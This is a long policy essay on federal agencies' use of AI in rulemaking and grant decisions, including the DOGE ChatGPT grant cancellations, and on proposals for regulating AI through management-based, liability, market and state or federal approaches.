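Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* that the administration's 2026 regulatory plan targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings. It is unknown how many of those actions involve AI. Coglianese's standard applies to all of them, because an agency needs reasons to rescind a rule just as it does to make one. He would not object to agencies using Gemini to polish the prose, but a 20-minute draft cannot replace the impact analysis.

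The best-documented case is the cancellation of humanities grants in April 2025. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon, of the federal court in Manhattan, described how a DOGE employee, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT. He asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. ChatGPT flagged grants for a whaling museum, a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of ancient Roman laws. DOGE combined its answers with a list from the agency's staff, and more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million were cancelled.

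The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and found no evidence that Fox or his colleague had meaningfully reviewed its reasons. In May 2026, she ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

Coglianese had predicted that courts would be unlikely to let officials rely on such answers, and this court did not allow it. But the ruling came 13 months after the terminations and did not rest on the arbitrary-and-capricious test, on which he had based his prediction. The ruling does not settle how a court would treat an AI-drafted rule with a plausible explanation.

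### Accuracy in practice

Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University, accepts that AI can help understaffed agencies with too much to regulate. In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (The Regulatory Review, May 2025), he argued that the administration was automating while getting rid of the people and safeguards that make automation safe. He thought a government that was laying off specialists and postponing its own minimum safeguards for AI showed little of the expertise or good faith needed to assess a tool's risks.

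This is a serious problem for Coglianese because his conditions also depend on in-house expertise. ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office. An agency that cuts its staff first may have nobody left to validate the tool, or to do the work if the tool fails. Karanicolas added that if a court found one AI-based enforcement action unlawful, the ruling could cast doubt on years of other actions that used the same system. He wants agencies to plan how they would retire each system.

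Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, opened The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) with a failure in Arkansas. In 2016, the state hired a software company to build an algorithm that would assess how much care disabled people needed. The algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Salem wrote that the program harmed nearly half of Arkansas Medicaid recipients, but it assessed only disabled people, so the figure probably refers to them.

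Coglianese could answer that Arkansas, the veterans' contracts and the humanities grants all involved poorly tested tools, so they do not count against validated ones. That is fair in principle. But if every failure shows only that an agency ignored the conditions, the practical question is how often agencies will follow them, and these cases are discouraging. Such cases attract lawsuits and reporters, though, so they are not evidence of how common failure is.

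A trial could provide better evidence. An agency could have officials and a machine decide the same disability claims separately, then ask independent experts to review a random sample without knowing which decisions were the machine's. The agency would publish the wrongful denials for each group of claimants and repeat the trial after adopting the machine. The independent review is essential because a machine that learns from past decisions may reproduce officials' mistakes, and would look accurate if the agency used those same decisions to grade it.

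### Reasons a court can review

Salem's main argument would apply even if the machine were accurate. Courts ask whether an agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important part of the problem. If nobody can tell which factors affected a model's output, the agency cannot answer. The model's own explanation does not help much, because it may not be the real reason for the output.

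Salem thinks buying AI from private companies makes this worse. Licenses often keep the training data secret, and language models learn partly from social media, including racist posts. An agency could therefore rely on race without knowing it.

Salem anticipated the reply that officials hide their motives too. Courts cope with this by checking whether agencies followed proper procedures. But he argued that courts do so only because government can't avoid relying on human officials, whereas it can avoid relying on AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower protections and freedom of information laws encourage them to be honest, but none of this applies to a model.

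Salem goes too far when he treats an improper influence on a model's training as an improper reason for the agency's decision. If the EPA got the idea for an ozone limit from ChatGPT and then did a full impact analysis, a court could review the analysis. Salem's argument is stronger for individual benefits, where the machine's score may be the whole decision. Coglianese is also most willing to use machines in these repetitive cases, because agencies can measure the machines' accuracy, but good average accuracy doesn't explain why a particular claimant lost.

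AI sometimes leaves more evidence than people do. Ascher (2026) observed in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that the exchange with ChatGPT made the government's discriminatory motive unusually clear. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, would let agencies use language models to review research or find weaknesses in a draft, but only where officials can meaningfully check the work.

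The humanities grantees learned about the prompt because they sued, but people affected by a regulation may never find out that AI wrote it. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, so potential challengers do not know which rules to contest (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel warns that AI may make agencies' justifications look better without improving their decisions.

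If agencies had to publish their prompts, the model's answers and the changes officials made, judges could see whether the stated reasons came before or after the decision. Rulings on a few such records would show whether existing law is as adaptable as Coglianese believes. Without disclosure, few of these cases are likely to reach a court.

### Political legitimacy

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, objects to automation even if it is accurate, unbiased and transparent. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (December 2025), he argued that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay decisions they oppose, which makes power harder to abuse. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms support human institutions, and "algoarchy" for one that has eliminated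 the places where people can resist.

Livermore wants caseworkers to keep the power to respond to what claimants tell them. He thinks keeping a person involved is not enough if that person only clicks "approve", or if an empathy worker can listen to a disability claimant but not change the result. He accepts that the right amount of automation varies. Albania plans to have an AI system choose all government suppliers, and he thinks the country's problems with corruption may justify this, although procurement can be political too.

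Livermore and Coglianese disagree about what a good official does. Coglianese wrote in 2022 that algorithms "do exactly what they are told" and saw this as an advantage, while Livermore fears a government whose instruments always obey.

The humanities case supports Livermore. Fox's colleague testified that DOGE moved quickly to stop government employees from "dragging their feet". The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare grants where the spreadsheet showed no connection to DEI, and DOGE refused. With ChatGPT, DOGE could produce reasons to cancel grants without the experts who would normally review them. But McDonald's objections failed because DOGE had taken over his authority, which it could have done without AI. The effective resistance came from the grantees and the court.

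Friction also has drawbacks that Livermore says little about. As Huq warned, a caseworker who can bend a rule for a sympathetic claimant can also use that discretion against one she dislikes. Officials can also obstruct a good policy as easily as a bad one.

There is little evidence about what the public would accept. Coglianese notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. But eBay customers can shop elsewhere, unlike people seeking disability benefits. Surveys of claimants under both systems, especially those who lost, would be more useful. Researchers could also study whether officials in heavily automated agencies still raise objections and whether those objections change anything. How much power unelected officials should have to resist an elected government is a question of political values that neither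 kind of research would settle.

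## How should AI be regulated?

Coglianese wants regulators to require each company that builds or uses risky AI to manage the risks itself, under government supervision. He argued for this in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, which The Regulatory Review published in January 2024 and which he adapted from a 2023 article in the TechREG Chronicle. He has since developed the idea with Colton Crum, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame.

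### Why Coglianese doubts fixed rules

Coglianese's argument starts from heterogeneity, the wide variety of AI systems, uses and harms. Hospitals use machine learning to find cancer, and credit card companies use it to spot fraud. A single carmaker may use it to drive cars, run a factory and manage inventory. Developers keep updating these systems, and new data can change how they perform. The harms include crashes, discrimination and loss of privacy.

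A prescriptive rule tells firms exactly what to do or how to build something. Coglianese thinks regulators will almost never know enough to write such rules for algorithms, and even a simple rule can fail to achieve its purpose. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, Coglianese and Crum gave the example of a ban on using racial data. A model could still use zip codes as a substitute for race, the problem Kreimer had raised at Penn, and the ban might stop developers from discovering that it was doing so.

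A performance standard sets a result to reach or avoid and leaves the means to the firm. It works only if the regulator can state the result precisely and check whether firms achieve it. Voluntary guidelines often set goals such as "fair", "safe" or "explainable" AI, which Coglianese considers too general to enforce. He accepts performance standards where AI is part of a larger system that regulators can test. For example, they can give a car with AI-assisted brakes the same braking test as any other car.

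General-purpose models such as ChatGPT are harder to test because people use them for so many things. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compared them to Swiss army knives. A restaurant might use such a model to take orders, which is fairly harmless. If the restaurant also uses it to answer questions about allergens, a mistake could threaten a customer's life, and a test of how well the model takes orders would not reveal that danger.

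Coglianese therefore favors management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for, monitor, document and correct the risks of their own activities. The regulator does not have to know each system as well as its developer does, or list every possible harm in advance. Governments already regulate food safety and chemical plant security this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, recommends similar practices for AI in a voluntary framework.

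### What a self-driving car company would have to do

In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a street in Arizona at night. Coglianese and Crum recount that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not tell whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human driver, who was supposed to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching TV on her phone.

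Under management-based regulation, the company would write down what the system is for and how it or the human driver could fail. It would then adopt procedures to reduce those risks, such as tests with pedestrians in the dark and checks that drivers are paying attention. It would record near misses, fix the problems they revealed and update the plan. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing, which could have prevented the crash.

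The table applies five kinds of regulation to the same car. The requirements are invented.

| Type of regulation | What the company must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Install a particular sensor and algorithm | May block a safer design |
| Performance standard | Stop for pedestrians in a set of night-time tests | Covers only the situations in the tests |
| Disclosure | Publish its test results | Buyers may not understand them |
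| Liability | Compensate people its cars injure | Applies only after someone is hurt |
| Management-based regulation | Look for risks, reduce them and keep records | The company may do it badly |

A performance standard might have worked at least as well as management-based regulation in preventing the crash, because regulators know that cars can hit pedestrians and can test for it. Management-based regulation has a clearer advantage with failures that nobody has thought to test for, which are more likely with general-purpose models.

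Coglianese and Crum would make the duties stricter for riskier systems. They suggest asking first whether a person doing the same job would face regulation. A program that recommends movies might need no special rules. A company whose model has leaked sensitive information might have to monitor it more often, or even get a regulator's approval for its management plan. They call this approach a "leash" because it leaves AI room to explore but requires a person to keep holding the other end.

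### Evidence from other industries

Coglianese warned in 2024 that companies may take their duties seriously at first and later treat them as routine paperwork. He said management-based regulation can reduce risks, but the evidence for its long-term effects is less clear.

Coglianese and Crum cite one study that found that toxic air pollution fell in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and another, on a federal food safety rule for juice, that found a decrease in foodborne illness. These results suggest that compulsory planning can change what companies do. But many of AI's harms are hard to measure, unlike pollution and foodborne illness. That difficulty is one of Coglianese's main reasons for choosing management-based regulation, but it also makes the approach hard to evaluate.

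### The White House applies the idea to federal agencies

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told federal agencies to address a wide range of AI risks. Coglianese praised the order's management-based approach in *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance*, which he wrote that fall for an American Bar Association newsletter. The Regulatory Review reprinted it.

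Coglianese concentrated on Section 10, which covered the government's own use of AI. About half of it was about hiring and training people who understand the technology, which he called the bedrock of the order. He wants agencies to keep their own experts even when contractors build the AI. Section 10 also required most agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board.

The White House budget office published a more detailed draft memo, which would require agencies to document an AI tool's purpose, expected benefits and risks before using it. Tools that could affect people's safety or rights would need a more rigorous assessment. If a tool affected rights, the agency would also have to test whether it harmed some demographic groups more than others. Coglianese compared these assessments to the environmental reviews that agencies already carry out.

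President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but many of its procedures survived. His budget office issued its own memo on speeding up federal use of AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI Governance Starts at Home* (2026), by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, the memo still pushes agencies to build internal governance structures and keep inventories of systems that affect safety or rights.

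In plans published in December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services promised a governance board and an inventory of its AI uses. High-impact systems would get a documented assessment, an independent review, testing before use and monitoring afterward. This is very close to what Coglianese had praised in 2023.

The two administrations disagree more about which risks matter. Biden's order directed the budget office to require checks for algorithmic discrimination. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, in which he accused Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination of forcing models to produce "false results". Management-based regulation requires an organization to look for problems, but someone still has to decide what counts as one.

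### Can regulators tell good management from paperwork?

Bouzoukas treats the health department's plan as a test of Coglianese's idea. The department expected about 70% more AI projects in fiscal year 2025, so its reviewers would be busy. It proposed to track measures such as the share of high-impact systems that had completed an independent review. Bouzoukas warned that such targets can encourage staff to rush assessments. He would also ask how often the department suspended a project because its reviewers were not satisfied.

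He also doubted that the department's public summaries would reveal the most important choices. Drawing on an earlier essay by Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan, he pointed out that a technical setting, such as the score at which a system flags a person, can be a policy decision. The public may never learn about that decision if the department buys the system from a company.

In The Regulatory Review in March 2026, Bouzoukas proposed "proof drills," which would require an organization to produce a record of a single outcome on demand. Such a record would be harder to fake than a general policy document, but even a complete record can describe a bad decision.

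Coglianese has suggested that companies might have to publish some of their records, as many developers already do voluntarily in "model cards" that describe a system and its test results. But he and Crum warn that companies can learn to score well on published tests while doing less about the real problems. They think regulators or outside auditors will have to check the companies' work.

Auditors may have their own reasons to be lenient. Some proposals would have the government license private organizations that compete to certify AI developers. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, objects that a strict certifier could lose customers to a more lenient one. The institute would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. But insurers have little data on rare disasters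 and no financial reason to prevent harms their policies do not cover.

Regulators could test auditors by giving them systems with known faults and counting how many they find. Repeating the test every few years would show whether standards were slipping. If auditors missed most of the serious faults, or companies ignored the faults auditors reported, Coglianese's approach would need much stronger enforcement or more fixed rules.

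### Fixed limits for severe risks

Coglianese advises regulators to keep the consequences of their mistakes small and to learn from failures. This is harder when a single failure could kill many people, because any improvement to a company's plan would come too late for the victims.

He and Crum do accept some fixed rules, though they expect them to play a limited part. For example, a law could require chatbots to give information about a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches by banning some uses, such as "social scoring" by governments, and requiring continuous risk management for high-risk systems.

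In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski wants regulators to go beyond requiring impact assessments and ask whether a system is too harmful for anyone to use. A company is unlikely to reach that conclusion about its main product, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to its managers.

Suppose a law banned the release of any AI model that would give a user workable instructions for making a biological weapon. The regulator could write this rule without knowing how to build a model, so Coglianese's main objection to prescriptive rules would not apply. Enforcing the rule would be harder than writing it, because testers cannot try every prompt, and Coglianese and Crum note that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards with a few clever prompts. Even though the law sets a fixed limit, the developer would therefore have to keep looking for failures after release.

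Independent testers could try to break a model's safeguards after its developer had certified them. If they often succeeded, regulators would have reason to delay the release of the most dangerous models, because a management plan would not be enough protection.

### Learning from experience, lawsuits and markets

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich think both supporters and opponents of regulation are too sure of themselves. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they recalled that officials once feared steam train passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, while neglecting the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. AI regulators may also be worrying about the wrong things, but waiting for certainty would let the technology shape society in the meantime. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser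 want governments to act now and change the rules as they learn.

Coglianese and Crum cite Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser as examples of academics who call for "guardrails", but their disagreement is mostly about the word. All four want rules that can adapt. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser pay more attention to why this is difficult. Political agreements are hard to reach, so governments prefer not to reopen them. The Pennsylvania study's proposal to review any AI law after three to five years would help, but reviews can also become an opportunity for lobbying. The European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act after pressure from the Trump Administration and before the act had fully come into force.

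Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, wants regulators to learn from lawsuits. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarizes her proposal, which draws on the Food and Drug Administration's experience with medical AI. The FDA traditionally requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. Because AI can change after approval, the agency is relying more on monitoring products already in use.

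In Riegel v. Medtronic, the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most product liability suits under state law. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, would allow a suit if it revealed a risk that the FDA had not considered. For example, if the FDA approved a scanner knowing that it missed 5% of tumors, patients could not sue over that risk. But if the scanner turned out to miss 20% of tumors in younger patients, and the FDA had never considered this, those patients could sue. The manufacturer would then have a strong reason to look for such problems and report them first. Sharkey called this a "feedback loop" between lawsuits and regulation.

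Coglianese and Crum agree that liability is useful because nobody has to predict the harm in advance. But it comes after the injury, and victims may struggle to prove whether the model's developer, the company that adapted the model or the person who used it caused the harm. Management-based regulation could make these cases easier by requiring companies to record which risks they knew about. Companies might respond by writing down less, so regulators would have to punish incomplete records.

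Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, would rely more on competition. In *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he argues that technology companies can test policies on millions of users and change them much faster than a government can. Customers can leave companies whose policies they dislike. Frazier admits that this requires a competitive market, and that a company might hide a safeguard that works well but hurts its business.

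His solution is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies would face lighter penalties for some harms in exchange for sharing more information with the government and making it easy for consumers to report problems. States could also have companies test different privacy notices and compare the results.

Frazier and Coglianese both want to use what companies know about their own products, but Coglianese would make risk management compulsory. The Arizona crash is a good reason to do so. It killed a woman who was crossing the street, and competition for customers gives companies much less reason to protect bystanders than to protect their customers.

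### State or federal rules

Frazier also opposes state laws that effectively regulate AI across the country. If a company has to change its model to satisfy one state, he argues, people in other states must live with the decisions of politicians they cannot vote out. He adds that legal fees for even a small task, such as updating a privacy policy, can use up about 10% of a startup's monthly budget.

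These arguments support federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that specifically target AI, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously that July, and Congress also left preemption out of its annual defense bill, according to JD Supra's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*.

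Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with burdensome AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress to override one. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create national rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) commented that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

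People disagree about how much trouble state laws cause. A commentary in Lawfare warned of 1,000 state AI bills. One of them, New York's RAISE Act, would have required annual outside inspections of AI developers. If several states passed similar laws, developers might need different auditors to measure different things. The Consumer Federation of America replied that many of the 1,000 bills only create task forces or provide money. It cited a tracker that listed 56 bills to regulate private companies' AI in general, six of which had passed by July 2025.

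The smaller number better reflects how many states are regulating AI companies, but a single law can affect every major developer. Illinois has since passed the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. The most useful evidence would show how much more developers spend when a second or third state adopts such a law. If states accepted each other's audits, the extra cost might be small, and Frazier's case for preemption would depend mainly on his argument about democracy.

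The federal government could also set strong standards while preserving state authority, as a contributor named Beier urged in a January 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review. States could then respond to new problems before Congress did, but companies would still face some differences between state rules.

Coglianese and Crum wrote that no single law or regulatory body will be enough to govern AI because its uses are so varied. Their argument would fit either several federal agencies or a mix of federal and state regulators, so it does not put Coglianese on either side of the preemption debate.

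His approach depends on what would replace the state laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without providing a federal replacement. Brookings proposes one: a federal license for the most advanced models, based on independent audits that follow national standards. Companies would then have one set of rules, and auditors would still check their work. If Congress preempted state audit laws and left only voluntary guidelines, companies could manage their risks however they liked, without the outside oversight his approach requires.
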